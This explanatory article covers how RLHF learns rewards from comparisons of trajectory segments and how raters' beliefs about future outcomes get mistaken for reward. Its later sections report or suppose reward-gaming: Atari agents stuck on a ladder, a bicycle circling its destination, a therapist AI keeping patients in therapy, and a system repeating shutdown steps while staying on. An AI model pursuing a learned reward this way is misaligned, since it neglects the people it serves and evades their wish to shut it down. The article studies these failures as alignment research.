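# Separating goals from beliefs when learning from preferences over partial trajectories

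## How a reward function is learned from choices between trajectories

Reward learning from human preferences is a way to tell an AI system what to do without writing down its objective. A person looks at two short stretches of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, an algorithm estimates a numerical measure of what the person wants, and a second algorithm trains the system to score well on that measure. Engineers have used the method on simulated robots, video games and, above all, language models. It is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

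The method depends on an assumption about why people choose one partial trajectory over another. They might like what happens in it, or they might expect it to lead to something good, and the recorded choice is the same in both cases. The easiest way to see how the standard procedure handles this ambiguity is through an example small enough to work by hand.

### A robot, a treasure and seven cells

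*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. A single row of seven cells, numbered from the left, keeps the essentials of this example. The robot starts in cell 2, the treasure is in cell 7, and the robot can step left or right.

The cell the robot occupies is its state, and a step left or right is an action. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given state and action. If the wheels slip one time in ten, going right from cell 2 takes the robot to cell 3 with probability 0.9 and leaves it in cell 2 with probability 0.1. The arithmetic below assumes the wheels never slip. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Always going right is a policy, and so is tossing a coin in every cell to choose the direction.

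The reward function, written r, assigns a number to each state and action, and expresses what the person wants for its own sake. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the step into the treasure cell gives an additional 10, after which the episode ends. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run. Going straight from cell 2 to the treasure takes five steps, so that run has a return of 10 − 5 = 5. Many applications also multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. This is called discounting, and with γ = 0.9 the same run has a return of about 2.5.

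The value function, V, is the total future reward a person expects from a state, given their beliefs about the environment and how the robot will behave from then on. Without discounting, V is 7 in cell 4 and 4 in cell 1 for an observer who expects the robot to head straight for the treasure. Both values are lower for an observer who expects it to dither. Misreading the map changes a person's V but not their r.

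### Why learn the reward, and why from short clips

In chess the reward is easy to write. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one, and 0 to everything else. There is no reward for having a queen, because the player values it only for helping to win. Few tasks have a reward this easy to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, with the reward written as a function of a robot's sensor readings. One can always write a simple reward, but the robot may well maximise it without producing anything the person wanted. Van Roy compares this to King Midas, whose wish was granted exactly as he stated it.

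A human can teach an agent by demonstration only if the human can do the task, which rules out steering a many-jointed robot with a nonhuman shape. A human can also score the agent's behavior as it happens, but deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to score all of it is too expensive. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people about less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, fitted a reward function to the answers, and used that function to score the rest.

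Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave those more consistently than absolute scores. The length of the clips was a compromise. People ultimately care about the whole future, but as Marklund and Van Roy point out, an infinite trajectory holds far more than anyone can take in. Even finite whole runs are slow to judge. Using clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work on full trajectories, in less than ten times the human time. Single frames did badly on the robot tasks, where matching the results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. Raters also needed a while to understand what they were looking at, so the researchers chose the shortest clip at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to length, which was between one and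 two seconds.

In the Atari game Qbert, training on real human choices never produced an agent that could beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of the game were confusing.

### From a choice to a reward

The popular form of the method dates from that 2017 paper, though its parts are older. The choice rule comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons, and several groups had already learned rewards from human preferences in small problems. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks, on tasks where nobody had hand-picked the relevant features.

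It begins by sampling two partial trajectories from the system's behaviour. A partial trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions, from a start state to an end state; many papers say "segment". From the row of cells, take these two:

- A: one step left, from cell 2 to cell 1.
- B: two steps right, from cell 2 through cell 3 to cell 4.

A person sees two clips and picks one. Christiano and colleagues compared clips of equal length within each task, though the rule does not require this. In their 2017 experiments, they counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers.

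Next comes a choice model, an assumed rule linking a reward function to the probability of each choice. The standard one scores each stretch by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. With the true reward function, A scores −1 and B scores −2. The logistic function then turns the difference into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

where G stands for the partial return. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, so the model predicts that the person picks A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95. Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Near-ties produce wavering choices and lopsided pairs produce steady ones, which seems about right for people, except that people also slip on easy questions. To allow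 for that, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a purely random answer, and this pulls the 0.73 down to 0.71.

So far the reward function was known and the choice was the unknown. Learning runs the other way. The algorithm starts from some guess at the reward, written r̂, and measures how badly that guess predicts the recorded choices. The measure is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\, y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

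Here p is the probability the model gives to the first stretch of a pair, and y is 1 if the person chose that stretch, 0 if they chose the other and ½ for a tie. For a clear choice, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the first guess puts −1 on every step. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

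If the person picks B, gradient descent adjusts the numbers in r̂ to reduce the loss. When the reward of each action in each cell is a separate adjustable number and the step size is 0.5, the update raises the reward of each of B's two steps by about 0.37 and lowers that of A's single step by the same amount. B's score rises from −2 to −1.27, A's falls from −1 to −1.37, and the predicted probability of B rises from 0.27 to 0.52. Training a neural network on thousands of comparisons adjusts the rewards of many similar states at once, but it still attributes each choice only to what happened in the two stretches, raising reward in the chosen one and lowering it in the other.

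The policy is then trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r̂ in place of the reward. The stages run concurrently. As the policy improves, the rater compares new pairs drawn from its behaviour, and these choices refine r̂. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the fitted function captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless identical rallies.

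With this loop, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. On Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 comparisons and the results were less consistent. They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

### Language models: one prompt, one decision

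Developers still use the same loss to fit reward models for chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good human-written answers. Then they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. In one of the survey's examples, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the person comparing them preferred the other's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source.

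In terms of the robot example, the prompt x is the start state and the response y is the partial trajectory that the person judges. Training usually treats the entire response as a single action, so the partial return has one term, r(x, y), and the logistic rule compares r(x, y) for the two responses. Liu and colleagues call this a contextual bandit, the standard name for a decision problem in which the agent sees the situation, takes one action, collects the reward and stops. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the same practice as learning from segments of length 1.

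*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) presents this description alongside a finer-grained one, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The reward model still scores only the finished response, so its score arrives at the last token. The transitions are trivial, because the next state, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines it, is the old text with the new token added. Under either description, the episode ends with the response, so the formal problem contains no later events for a rater to have beliefs about. That changes when a system converses over several turns or uses tools. *SeeUPO* (2026) describes a single-turn task, at the level of whole turns, as a bandit problem, while a multi-turn task has real state transitions that depend on how the environment responds.

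Policy training has gained one standard safeguard. A policy that maximises an imperfect reward model can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and τ sets how heavily this change is penalised. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation.

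Rewards now also come from sources other than human choices. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists automatic checks, used mostly for mathematics and code, and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift from reward models that output only a score towards ones that also write a critique. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), however, still describes a reward model fitted to Bradley–Terry comparisons as the typical way to align a language model, and notes that systems that generate rubrics often need preference data themselves.

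### What the score leaves out

In the row-of-cells example, stretch B ends three steps from the treasure and stretch A ends six steps from it, but partial return ignores both distances. It ranks A higher because A is shorter, even though A's only step goes the wrong way. If someone picks B because it gets the robot closer, the model can represent that choice only as a mistake or as a sign that the person likes steps to the right.

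Christiano and colleagues instructed their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," and for Atari they added that an agent's remaining lives and current level did not matter. But the same instructions had contractors play each game for five minutes before judging, because short clips are hard to interpret without knowing the game. A rater who has just played Breakout can guess what follows when the ball is dropping and the paddle is on the far side of the screen, and that expectation may affect the answer despite the instruction. Knox and colleagues found that people's actual choices fit better with a rule that also includes factors beyond the rewards in the clip. They count nearly all the influential recent work, including the work on language models, as using partial return, which assumes that the choice depends only on the reward inside the clip and not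 on what the person expects to happen next.

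## How beliefs about what happens next enter a choice

People's choices often depend on what they expect to happen later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the examples of a buyer who may consider how well each of two cars will age and a diner who may order with later health in mind. Someone comparing two clips of a robot can also consider what might happen after each clip ends. Two alternatives to partial return include such expectations in the choice model.

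### Three scores for a clip

In symbols, the partial return of a clip that runs from state s₀ to state s_T is

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

The bootstrapped return adds the value that the person assigns to the end state:

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" means using an estimate of later reward in place of reward not yet received. Marklund and Van Roy propose this score as a model of human choice, where V is the person's own estimate of later reward, even if it is wrong. In chess, a captured queen affects V but not the reward r.

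Cumulative advantage needs one more quantity. Write Q\*(s, a) for the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and V\*(s) for the total expected from acting as well as possible straight away. The difference Q\* − V\* is the advantage of the action. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its size is the expected reward that the action throws away. Adding these up gives

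$$\text{cumulative advantage} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\,Q_*(s_t,a_t) - V_*(s_t)\,\big]$$

Knox and colleagues proposed a choice model based on regret, which is the negative of this sum. The logistic rule from the previous section can use any of the three scores without changes to the rest of the method.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall until just before it crashes. In the other, a car about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty inside either clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return. The second has the higher bootstrapped return, because being safe has a higher value than being about to hit a wall, and the higher cumulative advantage, because the driver did the right thing.

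### One goal, two maps

Marklund and Van Roy show how beliefs matter with a treasure grid, and a corridor keeps the arithmetic short. Add a cell to the left of the row in the previous section, so that the cells run from 0 to 7, and put the robot in cell 1. The treasure in cell 7 still pays 10 and every step still costs 1. A person compares two clips:

- A: one step left, from cell 1 to cell 0.
- B: two steps right, from cell 1 through cell 2 to cell 3.

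As before, the partial returns are −1 and −2, so the partial-return rule gives A a probability of 0.73 whatever the person believes.

Suppose the person thinks the corridor has a wall at each end and that the robot will head straight for the treasure after the clip ends. Cell 0 is seven steps from the treasure, so V(0) is 10 − 7 = 3 and the bootstrapped return of A is −1 + 3 = 2. Cell 3 is four steps away, so V(3) is 6 and the bootstrapped return of B is −2 + 6 = 4. The probability of A falls to 0.12.

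Another person wants the same thing but thinks the corridor wraps around, so that a robot leaving by the left end reappears at the right. Cell 0 is then one step from the treasure, so V(0) is 9 and A scores 8. B still scores 4, since cell 3 is four steps from the treasure in either direction. The probability of A is now 0.98.

| Score | Believed map | A | B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
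| Partial return | either | −1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Bootstrapped return | walls | 2 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Bootstrapped return | wraps around | 8 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Cumulative advantage | walls | −2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Cumulative advantage | wraps around | 0 | −4 | 0.98 |

The reward function is the same in every row, but the favourite changes with the map the person believes in. The partial-return prediction of 0.73 is too high for the person who believes the map has walls and too low for the person who believes it wraps around. A learner that fits rewards to these choices with the partial-return rule will tend to infer that one of them likes steps to the right and the other likes steps to the left, even though both want only the treasure.

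### When advantage and bootstrapped return agree

Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return give the same probabilities in the table. This follows from a short derivation, which Knox and colleagues give for regret. If transitions are deterministic, meaning that each action has one certain outcome, and the person knows that outcome, then Q\*(s, a) is the reward for the step plus V\* of the next state. Put that into the sum:

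$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\,r(s_t,a_t) + V_*(s_{t+1}) - V_*(s_t)\,\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V_*(s_T) - V_*(s_0)$$

The value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Cumulative advantage is therefore the bootstrapped return minus the value of the start state, if the bootstrapped return also uses V\*. In the walled corridor, V\*(1) is 4, which turns the scores of 2 and 4 into −2 and 0. Both clips start in cell 1, so the subtraction does not change the comparison.

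The choice between bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage matters when the clips start in different places. With walls, suppose one robot steps left from cell 6 to cell 5 and another steps right from cell 1 to cell 2. Each step has a reward of −1, so their partial returns tie. Their bootstrapped returns are 7 and 4, which gives the first robot a 0.95 probability of being preferred, even though it moved away from the treasure, because it is still much closer. Their cumulative advantages are −2 and 0, which gives the second robot a probability of 0.88 because it moved the right way. A person asked which clip is better could reasonably judge either the robot's situation or how well it acted.

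The two scores also differ when outcomes depend on chance, because bootstrapped return includes luck and cumulative advantage does not. Suppose the wheels slip one time in ten and the robot, trying to go right, stays where it is. Going right was still the best action, so its advantage is 0. But the robot has incurred the step's penalty without moving, so its bootstrapped return is 1 below the value of the start state. When the step succeeds, the bootstrapped return is about 0.11 above that value, and over many attempts these differences average to zero.

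False beliefs can also break the identity. Suppose the robot steps left from cell 0 and bumps into a wall. A viewer who thinks the corridor wraps around believes the step leads to the treasure, and so gives it an advantage of 0. The bootstrapped return uses the robot's actual position, which is still cell 0, so it is −1 + 9 = 8. That is one less than the value of 9 that the viewer gives to the start. In clips A and B, every step leads where the viewer expects, which is why the identity held there on both maps.

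A real viewer who saw the bump might stop believing that the corridor wraps around. Marklund and Van Roy's model keeps the person's beliefs fixed during a clip, but they suggest updating the beliefs as a possible extension.

### Which beliefs go into the value

So far the disagreement has been about the environment's transition probabilities. The value of an end state also depends on who acts after the clip and how well. Suppose the walls stay in place, but the person expects the robot to choose left or right by coin toss at every step, where a step into the left wall loses 1 point and leaves the robot in cell 0. The journey to the treasure then takes an average of 56 steps from cell 0 and 44 from cell 3. Because a head start is worth much more when the robot moves at random, B now leads by 11 points instead of 2, and the person is almost certain to choose it.

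At the other extreme, someone who expects the run to stop with the clip gives every end state a value of zero. Their bootstrapped return then equals the partial return, and they again favour A, with probability 0.73. So a person with foresight can still follow the partial-return rule if they think nothing comes after the clip.

The two forward-looking models assume different things about the person. The regret model compares each action with the best one available, so it assumes that the rater can recognise good play. Knox and colleagues concede that this assumption holds less well for raters with less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy's model allows the person to imagine any later policy, good or bad, and any transition probabilities, but the learner must then estimate V as another unknown.

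The person may also be unable to see relevant facts. The camera may show which cell the robot is in but not a locked door between cells 5 and 6, or a nearly flat battery. Someone who understands doors and batteries perfectly can still misjudge the end state because they are wrong about the robot's current situation. Hidden facts, such as a collision out of shot, can also distort the sum of rewards inside the clip, so they can mislead even a rater who judges only what the clip contains. Marklund and Van Roy's model does not cover this case because it assumes that the person's goals depend on states they can observe. They note that when this assumption fails, an agent may have an incentive to produce trajectories that merely look good.

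### The delivery game

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues gave an early hint that raters look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy interpret the results as showing that reward functions fitted with the partial-return rule reflected anticipated reward, and Marklund and colleagues repeat the observation. This is indirect evidence about people, since a neural network may assign reward to behaviour that usually comes just before a success because the two appear together in the clips, even if every rater judged only what was on the screen.

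Knox and colleagues ran a more direct test, using a game whose reward function they had written. They recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them $5 each. The players drove a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the run. Each step cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A roadblock cost 1 more, and a coin earned 1. The instructions presented all of these amounts as money and told players to maximise the van's financial outcome.

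Players practised on small maps that each taught a rule or two, then drove twice on the map used in the study. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three steps long. The researchers dropped 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs. These exclusions removed almost two-thirds of the recruits, so the results describe people who had understood the game.

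Knox and colleagues knew the rewards and the map, so they could calculate V\* for every cell. They grouped pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount, and tested whether the change in value from the start of a clip to its end still helped predict people's answers. It did in both groups large enough to test, with rank correlations of at least 0.3, which partial return alone cannot explain.

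They then measured how well each model predicted answers that they had held back from fitting, using the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Three free weights | 0.548 |

Partial return's loss of 0.620 is roughly what a model would score if it gave a probability of 0.54 to every answer that people actually gave, and regret's loss of 0.573 corresponds to about 0.56, so neither model predicts individual answers well. But regret achieves about five-sixths of the most flexible model's improvement over a coin toss, while partial return achieves only half. The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which partial return and regret predict opposite answers, so the size of the gap might be different for clips drawn at random. Allowing for a constant share of random answers, as Christiano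 and colleagues had done with their 10%, improved none of the models.

The flexible model, which is the most informative, gives separate weights to the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. With the largest weight scaled to 1, the fitted weights were −0.53, 1.00 and 0.94. If people had judged clips by partial return alone, the weights would have been 0, 1 and 0. Instead, where the van ended up counted for almost as much as what happened during the clip.

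Cumulative advantage would give weights of −1, 1 and 1, and bootstrapped return would give 0, 1 and 1. The fitted weights are closer to regret than to partial return, as Knox and colleagues point out, but they are almost as close to bootstrapped return, because the weight on the start state falls about halfway between −1 and 0. The data are therefore good evidence that people look ahead but weak evidence about which forward-looking score they use. The players may have mixed the two scores, or some may have judged positions while others judged driving.

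### What the learned policies add

The regret model, which described people's choices better, also led to somewhat better driving. Knox and colleagues fitted a reward function with each model, computed the best policy for it, and scored that policy with the true rewards. A score of 0 matches random driving and 1 is the best possible. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced policies that scored above 0.9. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model reached that level more often, though at the smallest sample size the difference in scores was not statistically significant. They also tested the bootstrapped return with optimal values, which they called "expected return", and the regret model matched or beat it on every split of the data.

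The advantage did not clearly carry over when Knox and colleagues tried the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same costs and prizes. The difference between regret and partial return was not statistically significant.

With only the first 1,437 answers collected by Knox and colleagues, regret produced a policy that scored 0.999, while partial return produced one that scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random. The −12.7 has more to do with which clips people were asked to compare than with how people choose. In that first batch, the two clips in a pair always contained the same number of steps before any run ended. Under the partial-return rule, adding a constant to the reward of every step then changes none of the predicted choices, so the model could not learn from these answers whether an extra step costs money or earns it. If the learned reward makes every step earn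 money, the van can score better by continuing to drive than by arriving. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch, including clips that ended early, to help the partial-return model, and this largely fixed the problem.

### What a game with known rules cannot show

The players had learned the rules and prices, could see the map, and made moves whose outcomes were deterministic. The test works because, under these conditions, the calculated V\* can stand in for what the players expected. The study provides little evidence about false beliefs, however, because nobody taught the players a wrong map. The results therefore cannot show whether a wrong map would reverse their choices, as it does in the corridor.

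We also cannot tell from the study whether players valued cells by the best route or by the route they would take themselves. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot and the best route was hard to find. A player who valued cells by their own imperfect route would have a different V from the calculated one, and the difference would appear as noise in the analysis. Nothing in the game happened by chance, so we cannot tell from the answers whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly.

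A direct test would give two groups the same payoffs but different maps and compare their choices. Marklund and Van Roy ran such a comparison only with simulated people, whose choices they generated from the bootstrapped return. Their simulation is useful for testing a learning algorithm, but it is not evidence about whether real people choose that way.

### Feedback as a message to the learner

All three scores assume that a person's answer reports how good a clip is. People giving feedback may also consider how the learner will interpret it. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) compared two accounts of this. A teacher might give treats as something for the learner to collect, or as comments on whether an action was right. If the lesson is to press a lever once, the two accounts are equivalent.

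A learner that takes praise to mean "that was right" and one that wants as much praise as possible can behave differently when they can go round in a loop. Suppose a dog has to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Its owner praises each step along the path and scolds each step into the garden. The first kind of dog goes into the house. The second may do better by turning back through the garden, putting up with the scolding, and walking the path again. Ho and colleagues looked for these loops in the feedback that people gave to virtual dogs, because a teacher who expected the dog to maximise praise should avoid creating them.

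In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). Their feedback for one six-step loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of them. Only one person's feedback suited a dog that maximises reward. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any move that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the door, so a dog could collect treats by pacing back and forth. Most people did think dogs take later outcomes into account, as 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

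In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved until it walked the route perfectly, then took the loop on the last day. Feedback for the loop still averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of the 37 people. Praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but did not disappear, which suggests some people were trying to wean it off rewards.

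*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) followed this up with three sets of experiments, in some of which people trained real learning algorithms that responded to their feedback. It again found a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. People who receive feedback seem to think of it in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

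Feedback on whether a move was correct resembles advantage, but advantage is never above zero, so it cannot add up to a positive total around a loop. Changes in V cannot either, because they cancel when the dog returns to where it started. The teachers gave positive numbers for correct moves, and those do add up. Most of these teachers wanted the dog in the house, but a learner that treated their praise as reward would have done better by staying outside. Because the teachers rated single steps and the experimenters set the target behaviour, these ratings do not show how people compare two clips. They do show that feedback can depend on the teacher's expectations about the learner as well as about the environment.

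## What goes wrong when expected future reward is learned as reward

Comparisons between clips can mislead a learner in much the same way as the dog owners' praise. When people choose partly by what they expect to come later, but the learner assumes they choose by partial return alone, the learned reward function rewards promising situations as if they were good in themselves. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value. For example, an AI assistant that sees a health-conscious diner choose vegetables over ice cream may conclude that the diner enjoys vegetables and cook them more often, when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream.

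Including some value in a reward function might help an agent learn, but in some environments it keeps the agent from doing the task as a person would. A robot that earns reward for getting closer to the treasure has a trail to follow before it has ever reached the treasure, and programmers often write such hints into a reward by hand. Marklund and colleagues show how this can fail with a three-state example, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026.

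### The degree of conflation

The agent in their example never stops, so they rank policies by average reward per step. Total future reward would grow without limit, so they measure value relative to the best achievable average, r\*. The value of a state, V\*, is the total extra reward an agent can expect from starting there and acting as well as possible, compared with earning r\* at every step. A learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value if

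$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some positive c, some constant k, and some β above 0 and no higher than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the learner has mistaken value itself for reward, and near 0 it has almost the right reward function. The definition includes c and k because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change which policy has the highest average.

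### Three states

The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and arrives in an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. It can stay there or move to the goal, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, and the intermediate state and the goal take one step each. A full round therefore averages 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 0.186 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1, which the agent gets by moving to the intermediate state and staying there.

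The values follow from these numbers. If the common state has a value of 0, the goal has a value of 20 − 0.186 = 19.81. The intermediate state is one costly step earlier, at 19.81 − 1 − 0.186 = 18.63. Mixing a little of this value into the true reward gives the following:

| | True reward | Value | Mixture, β = 0.06 | Mixture, β = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 18.63 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
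| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.99 | 19.99 |
| Average from going round | 0.186 | 0.377 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| Average from staying at the intermediate state | −1 | 18.63 | 0.178 | 0.374 |

With β = 0.06, going round still earns slightly more learned reward than staying in the intermediate state, so an agent that maximises learned reward behaves optimally, and testing it at this value would reveal no problem. The two options earn equal learned reward at about β = 0.061. Just above that, the agent stays in the intermediate state forever, and its true average reward drops from the best possible to the worst.

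Such a small amount of conflation is enough because the agent can spend every step in the intermediate state but at most one step in 102 at the goal. One extra point of learned reward in the intermediate state therefore raises the average from staying there by as much as 102 extra points at the goal would raise the average from going round. The value of the intermediate state is also nearly as large as the prize, so 6% of it already outweighs the penalty for being there.

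For large M and small ε, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε. With a prize of 1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the common state, it is about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce an average of −1. The conditions in their proof are stricter than necessary. For β = 0.06, they require a prize above 2,500, but by direct calculation 21 is enough when ε = 0.01.

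### When to expect this failure

Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make the environment so sensitive. States with high reward are hard to revisit, and the agent can visit some states with low reward but high value any number of times.

The trap depends on both features of the example. If every attempt to leave the common state succeeds (ε = 1), a round takes three steps and earns 6.3 per step, and no degree of conflation makes staying in the intermediate state worthwhile. The trap also disappears if the agent has to leave the intermediate state after one step, because it can't stay there to collect the misplaced reward.

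Handwritten rewards have failed in this way for decades. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 example in which designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving closer to a destination, and it learned to circle the destination without arriving. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Real therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that learned its reward from comparisons of therapy transcripts might come to value the one-minute exercise for its own sake. It would then earn more reward by keeping a patient on one-minute exercises indefinitely than by curing the patient, who would leave.

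Their other hypothetical concerns shutdown. If a person wants a system to shut itself down, steps towards shutdown have high value, and a learned reward function might reward those steps. The system could then get more reward by staying on and repeating them. This differs from the familiar worry that a system resists shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve some other goal.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They also warn that their definition is probably too restrictive for real settings, because it requires exactly the same mixture in every state. They expect people's anticipation of later reward to influence learned rewards heavily, but they do not offer a looser definition or estimate β for any real system.

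### How one-step comparisons can recover value itself

The mixture so far was an assumption. Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary reward learning can produce conflation, in its most extreme form.

Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, while the learner fits partial return. The two clips in each pair begin in the same state and last one step. Rewards depend only on the state, and the learner counts the reward of the state in which each clip ends. The start state then contributes equally to both clips and drops out. If the clips end in states s and s′, the person's choice probability depends on V(s) − V(s′), and the learner tries to match it with r̂(s) − r̂(s′). With unlimited data, the best fit makes these differences equal:

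$$\hat r(s) - \hat r(s') = V(s) - V(s')$$

If comparisons link all the states, directly or through a chain, r̂ equals V plus a constant. This result requires the shared start and rewards that don't depend on actions. In a different set-up, the fit can divide the credit differently.

In the three-state example, the person compares remaining in the intermediate state with reaching the goal. Reaching the goal has a value only 1.19 higher, so the person picks it about 77% of the time, and the learner infers that the goal's reward is 1.19 higher than the intermediate state's. The true difference is 21. The person also compares arriving in the intermediate state with remaining in the common state. From this, the learner infers that the intermediate state's reward is 18.63 higher than the common state's, although the intermediate state's true reward is −1. An agent trained on these inferred rewards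 stays in the intermediate state. When ε = 0.01, this happens for any prize above about 1.01.

This example assumes unlimited data. With a gap of 18.63, a person would make the less likely choice about once in 120 million comparisons, so no real dataset could determine the gap precisely. But a learner trained only on unanimous choices would still give the intermediate state a much higher reward than the common state, and that error causes the harm.

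Longer clips contain more of the rewards, so the fit recovers a blend of reward and value rather than value alone. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but their proof covers only one-step clips.

The derivation does not require V to be accurate. If someone wrongly believes that the corridor from the previous section wraps around, the reward learned from their one-step comparisons would be high for standing at the wrong end.

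### Evidence from Atari

Researchers had already seen agents get stuck this way in video game experiments. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games, using expert demonstrations and comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In one test, they froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents scored much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them. As training went on, the reward predicted by the frozen model rose while the game score fell sharply.

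In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They interpret this as conflation, because the top rung is valuable only for what comes next, and the agent can easily revisit it but can complete the level only once. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed. They attribute this to a separate problem, in which the learned reward is given for almost catching the suspect. A model that cannot distinguish a near miss from a catch would make this error even if no rater had considered future reward.

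The ladder is also weaker evidence about human foresight than it first appears. In most of the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a program made the choices by comparing the game points earned in each clip, without predicting what would happen afterward. The frozen models apparently came from those experiments, because the researchers took them from the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human choices. Ibarz and colleagues instead point to imprecise timing, since the learned reward can arrive a few steps before the points. This hardly matters over a long stretch of play, unless the agent can keep repeating the moment just before it earns the points.

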